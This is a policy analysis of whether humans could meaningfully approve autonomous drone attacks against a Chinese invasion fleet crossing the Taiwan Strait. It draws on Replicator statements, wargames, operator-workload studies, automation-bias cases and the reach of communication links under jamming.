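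People drew different conclusions from the launch. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* described a plan to field thousands of autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US military's National Defense University, presented Hicks as arguing that the United States must field such weapons to win. Hicks herself said that attritable autonomous systems and weapons "are not synonymous", a remark that the advocacy group Public Citizen quotes and found too vague. The group also argued that autonomous weapons are unethical even if a human is "ultimately" responsible for them.

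In December 2024, near the end of her term, Hicks told a London audience that Replicator would speed up the spread of "responsible autonomy", according to the Department of Defense (2024). This phrase does not identify a decision point either.

### What officials said after Hicks

*Move Fast and Scale*, a history of Replicator that Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, published in June 2026, explains how they set its goals, found the money and kept it secret. The book does not discuss who would decide to fire, but it does report that Replicator's second group of purchases, which the Pentagon announced in November 2024, emphasized software for resilient communications, for command and control, and for cooperation between different kinds of drones under heavy attack.

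This suggests that the Pentagon intended to stay in contact with the drones after launch, but it is not evidence that an operator would approve each attack. Drones also need communication links to share what they see and to avoid all hitting the same ship, and a commander may want reports from them without wanting to choose their targets.

The later remarks that Hicks and Sherman quote are about progress. Hegseth told Congress about "enormous strides". In September 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said Replicator would continue. In December Paparo said it was "very much alive" and that his forces were holding live exercises "in secure spaces where we can do our maximum learning". None of the three officials repeated or withdrew Hicks's assurance about human responsibility in these remarks, and the memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command does not clarify whether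 it still stands.

This doesn't show much, because Paparo was answering a journalist's question about Replicator's progress. Officials may also think that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, already covers the subject.

### What would jamming take away?

The table compares the point at which a person decides with the communications that each source expects to have.

| Source | When a person decides | Contact assumed with the weapon | Do the two fit? |
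|---|---|---|---|
| Pettyjohn and Campbell, 80 to 40 km | Before launch, for an area | None needed after launch | Yes |
| Pettyjohn and Campbell, 40 to 5 km | Before launch, for mines and patrolling missiles; not stated for attack drones | None needed for mines and missiles; not stated for attack drones | Yes for mines and missiles; unclear for attack drones |
| Pettyjohn and Campbell, last 5 km | In flight, when the pilot marks a target | A short video link until the drone locks on | Yes, if the pilot marks the target before the link breaks |
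| Pettyjohn and Campbell, beach | In flight for small drones; not stated for armed ground vehicles | A wire or a short radio link | Yes by wire; by radio, only if the lock comes in time |
| Clark and Patt | Before launch, when someone programs the rules | None with the drones; a working network for distant missiles | Yes for the drones; doubtful for the missiles |
| Hicks in 2023, as quoted by The Hill | Not stated | Possibly none | Impossible to tell |
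| Pentagon leaders in 2025, as quoted by Hicks and Sherman | Not stated | Not stated | Impossible to tell |

The two think-tank plans are consistent in what they promise about human supervision, even though they describe a war in which supervisors cannot reach their weapons. Clark and Patt do not promise supervision after launch. Pettyjohn and Campbell rely on it only near the shore, where the links are short, and they give the drones a way to finish an attack if a link fails. Farther out, the only human decision they need is a commander's approval before launch, which Chinese jammers cannot undo.

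The criticism applies more strongly to the official statements. If "always a human responsible" means that a person would approve each attack, there is good reason to doubt that this would be possible under the jamming Hicks expected. But she may have meant only that a commander would answer for the result. In that case there is no contradiction, but she promised much less than she seemed to.

Even if a plan requires only approval before launch, jamming can still prevent a commander from calling off an attack. Suppose a commander approves a kill box for six hours, and two hours later the two sides agree to a ceasefire. The commander can recall the drones only if the link still works. Otherwise they continue until their time limit, if anyone has set one. Drones can sink ships without a way to stop the attack, so planners may not list one as a requirement, even though a commander could badly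 need it.

The approval also has to reach the people who launch the drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Taiwan's small mobile units to hide through days of missile strikes and then attack the fleet. By then, some units may have lost contact with headquarters. A general could give them permission in advance, perhaps before the strikes begin. A junior officer would then decide whether to fire, using an out-of-date report of the fleet's position. Even if advance approval works, it may not count as human control.

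### What the secrecy hides

The American plan may resemble either of these proposals or neither. Clark and Patt published theirs about three months before Paparo spoke of an "unmanned hellscape", but the timing does not show that his staff adopted their ideas about firing.

Hicks kept the details secret on purpose. In November 2023 she told the Defense Writers Group (2023) that she might not announce which drones the Pentagon chose, because one aim was to create dilemmas for China. She said she had briefed Congress in classified sessions, so some people outside the Pentagon may know much more than the public. The Pentagon finished a classification guide for Replicator in spring 2024. Hicks and Sherman write that such guides keep adversaries from learning about hardware, technology and "operational deployment strategies". They also write that they had decided some details would never become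 public.

As a result, the public does not know whether American commanders plan to use kill boxes over the strait, which officers could approve them, or which drones can choose a ship. It also does not know whether Paparo's exercises include jamming, or what the drones do when they lose their links.

Militaries have good reason to hide what a drone does when it loses contact. If China knew that a certain drone turned back, it could defeat that drone with jammers alone. If it knew that an underwater vehicle always let two ships pass and attacked the third, it could send a cheap ship third. Knowing the rank of the officer who approves a kill box would be less useful, although it might help China choose which headquarters to bomb.

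## How many attacks would it take to stop an invasion fleet?

Stopping 100 ships with drones alone might take about 10,000 launches, or 1,000 an hour if the defenders had ten hours. These figures are based on guesses, and changing a single guess can cut the total to 2,500 or raise it to 25,000. Even 2,500 launches in ten hours would be a problem for anyone who wants a person to approve every attack, because it would require one approval about every 14 seconds.

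### How many ships would cross?

Published estimates of the fleet's size differ in which ships they include. David Ochmanek, a RAND Corporation researcher and former Pentagon official, refers to "hundreds of ships" carrying the landing force. An imagined 2029 crossing described in War on the Rocks also involves hundreds of ships, but these are warships.

A wargame gives a smaller number for amphibious ships, the ones that matter most. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian 2023) describes 24 runs of a simulated invasion by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the scenario the designers thought most likely, China lost an average of 86 amphibious ships, or 90% of its total, so it must have started with about 96. Losses in another scenario imply about 106, with a similar number of escorts.

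Civilian ships are the hardest to count. In the game, China had many roll-on, roll-off ferries, which vehicles can drive on and off. Defenders might have left normal ferries for later because they need a port, but the modified ferries that Shugart describes don't, so defenders would have to treat them as part of the first wave.

Counting ships also understates the effect of sinking one early, because each ship has to make many crossings and sinking it on the first prevents all the later ones. The CSIS designers measured China's lift in tons delivered every three and a half days, using unloading rates from Normandy and Okinawa. In one variation, they cut the rate by 30% to match the British in the Falklands.

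The number of ships China would have to lose for an invasion to fail depends on the circumstances. In the most likely scenario, China lost nine-tenths of its amphibious fleet and the invasion failed. In a deliberately bleak scenario, in which Japan stayed neutral and American bombers had no effect, China lost two-thirds of that fleet but still won, because its troops had by then captured ports and airports and no longer depended on landing craft.

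### What happened in the wargames

The CSIS designers wanted rules, rather than an umpire's opinion, to settle each battle. They based the rules on past wars and weapons data. Players gave orders for half a week at a time, and most games covered about three weeks of fighting.

The team played the most likely scenario three times. China clearly lost two of the games, in which its troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days. The third was a stalemate that was going badly for China. The United States lost two aircraft carriers and between 168 and 372 aircraft in each game.

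China lost an average of 138 major ships in the wargame, and drones played very little part in those losses. The game's rules allowed only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field, and its report came out seven months before Hicks announced Replicator. Submarines, along with missiles fired from American aircraft and Taiwanese shore batteries, sank many of the ships. The United States used all of its roughly 450 LRASMs, its best long-range anti-ship missile, in the first week.

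The designers also played one game in which Taiwan fought alone. Its shore batteries sank 17 amphibious ships and 17 escorts in ten days, before they ran out of missiles or China destroyed them. Chinese tanks reached the presidential palace in Taipei after ten weeks. One game is weak evidence, but it shows why Taiwan might want a large stock of cheap weapons that can hit ships.

TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* describes simulations by the US Air Force and RAND in which drones were decisive. Ochmanek, who worked on the simulations, asked his audience to imagine 1,000 uncrewed aircraft over Taiwan and the strait. They would fly ahead of the crewed fighters and look for targets. Each would look like an F-35 to Chinese radar operators, who would waste expensive missiles on them. When several drones detected a possible destroyer, they would compare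 sensor data, software would nominate it as a target, and the network would steer an incoming weapon to it.

In the Air Force's 2020 game, most of the drones served as sensors, and a few carried weapons for use against targets such as small boats crossing from the mainland. The 1,000 drones therefore indicate how many it might take to find the fleet. Other weapons would do most of the damage. Ochmanek's drones also fly at nearly the speed of sound, unlike the cheap propeller-driven kind. Some of the officers judging a later Air Force game were "a little bit skeptical about all the magic", he recalled.

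CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) used a tabletop exercise to come up with ways of using drones. Such exercises work well for that, but they are a poor way to measure how many drones would hit. The paper recommends one-way attack drones with "relatively simple autonomy" to overwhelm the fleet's air defences, but concludes that drones alone would not win the war.

More recently, CSIS ran a wargame of a blockade 26 times. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes how a blockade might begin, with Chinese coast guard and militia vessels boarding merchant ships bound for Taiwan. A blockade might involve no landing fleet to attack, so the arithmetic that follows applies only to an invasion.

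American planners have become more confident in the defender's advantage, according to The Economist. They long held that an attacker needs three times the defender's firepower, but now think the figure is closer to 20 or even 30 times. Nobody can convert such a ratio into a number of launches.

### From ships to launches

A simple formula gives a rough number:

**launches = ships to stop × hits per ship ÷ probability that one launched drone hits**

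The probability that a drone hits a ship is the hardest input to estimate, because a drone can fail at every stage of its trip. Suppose that defenders launch 10,000 drones and 80% reach the search area, while the rest break down or lose their way. If 60% of those 8,000 pick out a real ship, and the others go for decoys or never detect the fleet, 4,800 remain. If guns, missiles and jammers stop 85% of these, 720 get through, and if 70% of those hit and explode, there are 504 hits. None of the four percentages comes from a test, but they show how a drone that does fairly well at most stages can still have only a 5% chance overall.

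Evidence from missiles suggests that 5% is not absurdly low. In the CSIS game, each interceptor had a 70% chance of stopping a missile, and ships fired two interceptors at a time, for a combined chance of 91%. Ships had several attempts to stop each missile, so only 5.6% of the slower cruise missiles and 7.4% of the supersonic ones hit.

Real ships have defended themselves less successfully than that. Cancian cites a study of attacks since 1967 in which 34 of the 124 missiles fired at alert, defending ships (27%) hit their targets. The designers therefore tried a variation in which 25% of missiles hit, and the Chinese fleet sank much faster.

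Attacking weapons can also hit less often in combat than in tests. Air Force tests of the AIM-9J, an air-to-air missile, predicted a 92% hit rate, but in Vietnam it hit 13% of the time. A similar gap between drone trials and combat would mean that about seven times as many launches were needed.

Missiles are an imperfect guide to drones. A slow drone is less likely to hit a ship because gunners have more time to shoot it down. But if cheap drones use up the fleet's interceptors, later drones are more likely to hit.

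The table assumes 100 ships, five hits on each, and ten hours. A ship doing 15 knots would need about six hours to cross the strait, which leaves some time for anchoring and unloading. The last column shows a peak in which an hour's worth of drones attacks within ten minutes.

| Chance that one launch hits | Launches needed | Average rate over ten hours | Average gap | Ten-minute peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
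| 2% | 25,000 | 2,500 an hour | 1.4 seconds | 250 a minute |
| 5% | 10,000 | 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 100 a minute |
| 20% | 2,500 | 250 an hour | 14.4 seconds | 25 a minute |

Peaks like these are likely because commanders would bunch the attacks on purpose. A ship can deal with 20 drones more easily if they come one at a time than all at once. The peak rate is six times the average, so a control room staffed for an average hour would have only a sixth of the people it needed at the peak.

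The assumed number of hits per ship could also be much too low. Hinote spoke of damage adding up over 10, 20 or 50 hits on one vessel. If stopping each ship takes 20 hits and each launch has a 5% chance of hitting, the total rises to 40,000 launches.

Even if every input were right, 10,000 launches would give each ship five hits only on average. If the defenders sent 100 drones at each of the 100 ships, and each drone had an independent 5% chance of hitting, about 44 ships would take four hits or fewer, while others would take eight or nine. Hitting 90% of the ships at least five times would take about 16,000 launches.

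Defenders could avoid some of this waste by sending later drones only at ships that were still moving. A person or system would have to observe the damage and relay that information to the drones. Jamming would disrupt that communication, and defenders who couldn't observe the results of their attacks would have to launch more drones.

### Ten hours or ten days?

The ten-hour limit is the main reason the rate looks frightening. Ochmanek thought that the United States and its allies might have a week to ten days to defeat an invasion, and in the CSIS games the amphibious fleet often lasted about that long. If defenders spread 10,000 launches evenly over ten days, they would make 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds. Aquilino's "1,000 targets for 24 hours" implies the same pace.

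An even spread is unrealistic too. Some nights would be quiet, and then a wave of landing craft would appear and everyone would fire at once. Planners can use the ten-day figure to work out how many shifts of operators a war would need, but they need the peak to work out how many people must be on duty when the wave arrives.

### Four million drones

According to yam News, the Taiwanese professor Chen Ping-hui estimates 4 million aerial drones and 10,000 sea drones for a high-intensity war. That is 400 times as many aerial drones as in the example. At 1,000 launches an hour, day and night, 4 million would last five and a half months.

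The two figures measure different things. The example covers attacks on 100 ships during one crossing. A whole war would also use up drones in scouting, in fighting on beaches and in cities, and in attacks on replacement ships. China would destroy other drones before anyone could launch them. Defense Priorities, a think tank that considers Taiwan's defences inadequate against an all-out invasion, expects Chinese missiles, rockets and drones to weaken the island's air defences and open the way for air attacks. Drone warehouses and launch crews would be obvious targets.

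Ukraine's experience makes Chen's total of 4 million drones look less extravagant. Ukraine made about 4.5 million drones in 2025, according to California Insider's *Taiwan Should Adopt Hellscape Drone Strategy to Deter China’s Invasion*, while Taiwan makes 8,000 to 10,000 small ones a year. At that rate, Taiwan would need at least 400 years to make 4 million. In Trench Art's *Taiwan Needs Drones Millions of Them*, Ian Easton of the US Naval War College also concludes from the war in Ukraine that intense fighting needs "massive munitions stockpiles".

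Ukraine uses many of its drones against individual soldiers and vehicles along a land front, and a fleet offers far fewer targets. So Chen's figure is more useful for planning drone production than for estimating how many decisions operators would face as the fleet crossed.

### Missiles and mines would do much of the sinking

The example also assumes that drones alone stop the fleet, but none of the main plans relies only on drones. If missiles and mines stopped 70 of the 100 ships, drones would have to stop the other 30, and the total at a 5% chance would fall to 3,000 launches.

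The formula does not apply to drones that commanders send mainly to draw fire. Such a drone succeeds when a ship fires an interceptor at it, even if the drone hits nothing. The number of drones needed depends on how many interceptors the ships carry and how readily their crews fire them. If the drones carry explosives, someone must still decide where they may attack.

Relying more on missiles would also slow the pace of decisions. Cancian expected the United States to have about 450 LRASMs in 2026 and 3,650 JASSM-ERs, a similar missile that may or may not be able to hit moving ships. Even if American forces fired all 4,100 in a week, they would average about 24 launches an hour. People could much more plausibly choose each target at that rate than at 1,000 an hour.

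But there may not be enough missiles for this. The United States fired thousands of missiles and drones in its war with Iran. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* quotes an article in which some administration officials doubted that the country could still fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan. With fewer missiles left, the defense would depend more on drones. It would also depend more on them if Taiwan fought alone, since Taiwan's shore batteries sank only about a sixth of the amphibious fleet in the CSIS game.

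### How many decisions is that?

The number of human decisions behind 10,000 launches depends on what each decision covers. If an operator chooses a ship for each drone, that takes 10,000 decisions. If each decision covers a salvo of 20 drones, it takes 500, or 50 an hour over ten hours. An operator who approves attacks in flight doesn't have to assess drones that broke down or were shot down on the way, but must still assess those that have detected a decoy. A commander who approves only the areas where drones may attack could cover all 10,000 launches with a handful of orders.

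The analysts who ran these exercises disagree about how much human control to expect. CNAS thought in 2024 that people would steer most future American drones, or at least choose their targets, and urged the Pentagon to train large numbers of pilots. Ochmanek thought it impractical to pilot hundreds or thousands of drones remotely, especially while China was attacking the satellites that carry the signals.

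## How many drones can one person supervise in battle?

How many drones one person can supervise depends on the job. A person can fly one camera-steered drone at a time, approve about 40 attacks an hour, or direct a swarm of about 100 small robots that find their own way.

A pilot steers a drone to its target and can do little else until it gets there. An approver checks a target found by a drone or another sensor, approves or rejects it, and moves on to the next. Someone who only watches and can stop an attack may have nothing to do for an hour, then a few seconds to notice a mistake. The number of pilots needed depends on how long the drones fly, while the number of approvers depends on how many targets come up each minute.

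### The crew behind one drone

In Ukraine, hitting a target with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Each drone in a strike has its own pilot. Another operator watches the sensors and looks for signs of jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander, who is often not the pilot, decides whether to attack.

An engineer can prepare the next drone while the first is in the air, and a commander can make decisions for several pilots. But *FleetScape* (2026), a paper about displays for people who supervise drones, notes that it is difficult for a pilot to fly several drones at once because flying even one through its camera is mentally demanding.

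"Uncrewed weapons actually require a lot of people," according to Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026). DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has asked industry for ways to make robots smarter and help them form teams, so that a few people could direct many more of them.

### Neglect time and interaction time

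Researchers call the number of machines one operator can manage at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

Suppose a drone needs one minute of attention and can then fly for nine minutes alone. It takes up one minute in every ten, or a tenth of the operator's time, so ten such drones would take up all of it. In general, the share of attention that one machine needs is its interaction time divided by the sum of its interaction time and neglect time. Fan-out is one divided by that share:

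**fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

For this drone, that gives 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The final 1 is the drone the operator is controlling while the other nine fly on their own. A drone that needs constant steering has a neglect time of almost zero, so its fan-out is 1.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that the formula can mislead in several ways. A designer can increase neglect time by making a robot slower, which doesn't help if the job requires speed. Robots also get in each other's way, and extra ones are useless when there are too few targets. An operator with more robots also has more to remember about each, so interaction time grows with the size of the fleet. For example, an operator who needs one minute per drone when supervising three may need two minutes per drone when supervising ten.

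### Drones that have to wait

The formula also assumes that the operator attends to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that drones spend waiting. A drone may have to queue while the operator deals with another, or the operator may not notice that it needs anything. Their version is:

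**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If the drone in the example waits half a minute in the queue and another minute before the operator notices it, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 1.5) + 1 = 4.6, so the operator can manage four drones instead of ten. Waiting is also dangerous, because a drone boat at 30 knots travels almost a kilometre each minute it waits for an answer.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, while the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the estimated number one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on how much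 help the software gave.

Problems that the operators had not noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting when there was little replanning to do and 72% when there was a lot.

In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even then, unnoticed problems reduced the estimated number of aircraft one operator could manage by 36%. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough. The experiment is better evidence that people overlook things while supervising highly automated aircraft than of how many drones one person could manage over the strait.

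### Can one person command 100 robots?

The best-known field test, from DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), gave a much larger number. The programme developed swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles for fighting in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

Their evidence comes from the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset saw a 3D model of the town with the robots moving through it. The commander gave orders such as "surveil this building", and the software usually chose which robots to send. The robots planned their own routes. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments, according to Oregon State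 University, where she works.

The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise in the room. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload. About 3% of the usable estimates over 12 shifts (377 of 12,181) reached that level.

The overloads were concentrated in the difficult periods. On the day that important visitors came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came on another day, when the radio network kept failing. The commander was then struggling to get 30 simulated robots to respond, which can evidently be harder than managing a working swarm of 100.

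One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose robots and the commander had to pick each one by hand. The commander said "we were flying blind" at another point, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

### What the test left out

On the visitors' day, one commander used 103 different vehicles over two hours, but not all at once, and some were simulated. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working at one time, all of them simulated. Simulated vehicles never got stuck in traffic, which had been a major source of work with the real ones. In the last shift, the team used 110 different vehicles, but two commanders divided the town between them.

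Both commanders had also helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years, so a soldier with a few weeks' training might do worse. The workload scores are uncertain too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft.

The exercise differed most from a battle over the strait in its targets. Printed tags, like large barcodes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. A robot's camera read the tag, and the software looked up what it meant, so the commanders never had to decide whether a blurry shape was a landing ship or a ferry carrying refugees. Adams and colleagues write that recognition software that makes mistakes, or reports how confident it is, could increase the commander's workload. Live video could increase it too. The team had tried video in earlier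 exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and bandwidth was limited.

Other people supported the commander by changing batteries, watching for accidents and keeping the network running. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work among five roles. Its commander followed the mission without giving the swarm orders, an operator turned the plan into orders, and a "swarm health engineer" looked after the network and any faulty robots. The other two roles were field operations officer and support staff.

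OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can direct about 100 robots when software handles most of the movement and targets are easy to recognize, but it provides almost no evidence that one person can judge 100 attacks.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have varied the size of the swarm, as would happen in battle when ships shot drones down or a new wave arrived. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, people made more mistakes than they did with a swarm of the same size that hadn't changed.

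This was an online test of ordinary people, and software could easily report a missing drone. Still, the finding matters for staffing because commanders would send drones in bunches, and a supervisor who coped with 20 drones all morning might do badly in the first minute with 60. Hunt and colleagues also think it's impractical to name one swarm size that a person can manage, because the number depends on the task, the display and how the drones behave.

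Armies and manufacturers have held demonstrations too. Sweden showed ten quadcopters sending video to troops on the ground (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). Thales, a French defence company, has begun flight trials of a swarm system for a single operator (Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*). The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*). These demonstrations show that one person can keep several drones flying. They would be more informative if the companies published how many wrong targets the operator caught.

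The Pentagon has offered $100 million in prizes for "Orchestrator", software that would let one person command a mixed fleet by voice or text, according to NextGen Defense. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes a Pentagon statement from November that the project had "advanced". The Pentagon will announce results when the programme ends.

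In earlier field exercises with Replicator systems, software often failed to identify targets or coordinate the fleet, according to a newspaper investigation that the radio station WJBC summarised. When this happens, human operators have to do the work the software was meant to take over.

### A thousand launches an hour

The number of people who would have to be on duty is the number of drones launched per hour multiplied by the time, in hours, that each one occupies a person. The launch rate worked out earlier was 1,000 an hour. Fan-out is less useful here because an attack drone may need a person's attention only once.

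If 1,000 drones launch each hour and each flies for half an hour, 500 are in the air at any moment, and they need 500 pilots. If people only approve each drone's target, and each approval takes one minute, 1,000 approvals take 1,000 minutes. Seventeen people could do that in an hour if they never paused and the targets arrived at even intervals.

People can't work at full load for long. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. At a 70% load, an approver handles 42 attacks an hour, so the job takes 24 people.

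The table adds two ways to reduce the number of staff needed. People could approve drones in salvos of 20, or they could look at each attack for ten seconds, with the power to stop it. The last column assumes that all of the hour's drones arrive within ten minutes and that nobody pauses.

| Job | Time per decision or flight | People needed without pauses | People needed at 70% load | People needed in a ten-minute peak |
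|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloting each drone | 30 minutes | 500 | 715 | 1,000 |
| Approving each attack | 1 minute | 17 | 24 | 100 |
| Approving salvos of 20 | 1 minute | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Watching each attack, with power to stop it | 10 seconds | 3 | 4 | 17 |

An army could field 500 pilots, but if each drone kept a whole Ukrainian-style crew busy, 1,500 to 3,000 people would be on duty at once. Sharing engineers and commanders between crews would reduce that number, while working in shifts would at least double the total staff needed. They would all need places to work that had escaped Chinese missile strikes. Ukraine manages to fly so many drones by spreading its crews along a very long front, with months to replace losses, whereas Taiwan's crews would have to do most of their work near a few beaches within days.

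Approvers are much easier to find than pilots, so as the number of drones grows, piloting every drone becomes impossible long before approving every attack does. Three shifts of 24 approvers come to 72 people, and even the 100 needed at the peak could fit in a few rooms. At 2,500 launches an hour, the defenders would need 1,250 pilots or 60 approvers.

The number of approvals could be even smaller, because many drones would never find a target. If only 480 of each 1,000 drones needed approval, as in the earlier example with the decoys left out, 12 people could handle the average hour.

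Suppose, though, that 24 approvers are on duty when 1,000 requests arrive within ten minutes. They deal with 240 in that time, and the other 760 wait. Clearing the backlog takes another 32 minutes, during which a ship at 15 knots moves about 15 km. Many of the drones would have run out of fuel or been shot down by then. Their commander would be under great pressure to let the remaining drones attack without approval.

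### Is a minute long enough to judge?

A person can press an approval button 42 times an hour, but whether each press is a decision depends on how often that person would notice the software's mistakes.

Suppose the software picks the right target 95% of the time. At 1,000 requests an hour, 50 would be wrong, and each of the 24 approvers would see about two of them. If the approvers catch four out of five mistakes, ten mistaken attacks an hour go ahead. If they catch one in five, 40 go ahead, and human approval is mostly a formality.

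People who work with a mostly reliable machine tend to accept its advice without enough checking and to miss problems it doesn't flag. Psychologists call this automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it, because they missed events it didn't flag and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

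The volunteers were students, and trained soldiers might be more careful, but soldiers have made similar mistakes with real weapons. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself.

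Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 accident summary that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The crew was fully trained, but the training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had limited information about other aircraft nearby. They had the authority to refuse to fire, but little evidence that the software was wrong.

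Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane, but nobody was killed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

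A drone approver can usually refuse an attack and lose only a cheap drone, whereas the Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them and that hesitating could get them killed. But the crew had only one target to think about in that minute, and the approver would have to consider one after another for hours.

### Better displays and bigger groups

Designers of swarm software would reply that nobody should be judging targets one after another. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising complex systems, argues that people can't make every decision for each aircraft in a team before the situation changes. Its design lets operators inspect what an aircraft has observed, where it is going and what messages it has received. They could then spend their time on doubtful cases.

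There is some evidence that improving the system can reduce a supervisor's workload. In a DARPA contest for robots exploring underground, each team could have one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) recounts how one team's supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects in the wrong places. The supervisor's workload grew with the number of robots, but seemingly small improvements to the system reduced it drastically. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators of the Patriot missile system more control, with changes to its displays, software and training.

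More help from the software can make operators perform worse. In one version of the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. When a lot of replanning was needed, their aircraft spent longer in the queue than those of operators who had only a visual timeline.

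Grouping targets can also save a lot of time. If all 20 drones in a salvo are heading for the same landing ship, one minute spent on the whole group is probably better than 20 hurried looks at the same picture. If they are heading for 20 different ships, the same minute gives the approver three seconds for each, and a wrongly identified ship is easy to miss.

The value of a one-minute approval depends heavily on where the target is. An approver may need only seconds to recognise twenty landing craft that have just left a Chinese transport and are moving towards a beach together. A single hull 60 km out at night could be a troopship, a decoy or a fishing boat, and the approver won't be able to tell which by looking at the same blurry image for longer. They would need a second sensor, and a drone with enough fuel to circle while someone checks.

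## Would the links between operators and drones survive?

Operators could probably reach their drones at least some of the time over the last few kilometres to a Taiwanese beach. A pilot steering a drone 60 km out by live video could easily lose contact with it if Chinese jammers were close to the drone. Short messages may still get through when video can't.

### Radio, relays, satellites and wires

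The simplest link is a radio on the ground and another on the drone. The frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth cuts them off. For two antennas with heights in metres, engineers estimate the greatest possible range like this:

**range in km ≈ 4.1 × (√first height + √second height)**

With a 10-metre mast on the shore, an operator can reach a drone boat's 2-metre antenna at about 19 km and a drone flying at 100 metres at about 54 km. If the flying drone drops to 5 metres to hide from a ship's radar, it goes out of range at 22 km. An antenna 1,000 metres up one of Taiwan's mountains could reach the boat at 135 km, as long as nobody jammed or destroyed it.

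An aircraft at 5,000 metres can relay messages to a boat almost 300 km away, but it has to stay at that height, where Chinese fighters and missiles can find it. In a mesh network, each drone passes on messages for the others, so losing one drone doesn't necessarily cut the link. But each time a drone passes on a message, it uses radio time, which leaves less for all the drones' video, and every transmission helps the enemy find the drone that sent it.

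Satellites can link operators to drones beyond the horizon. Those in geostationary orbit stay above one spot on the equator at a height of about 35,800 km. At that distance, sending a picture to the operator and a reply to the drone takes about half a second, even at the speed of light. That delay is fine for approving an attack but awkward for steering a small drone, which flies 13 metres in that time at 100 km/h. Satellites in low orbit have much less delay, but each one passes overhead quickly, so a continuous service needs hundreds or thousands of them.

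The largest such service is SpaceX's Starlink, with about 10,000 satellites. In April 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats and flying drones together in California, and Starlink had trouble carrying enough data to control several vehicles at once. That August, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen drone boats floating idle off the Californian coast for almost an hour. Neither incident involved jamming. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Marine Link, describes both incidents from Navy documents that Reuters obtained. Clark, the Hudson Institute analyst, told Reuters that a cheap service available everywhere was worth the risk.

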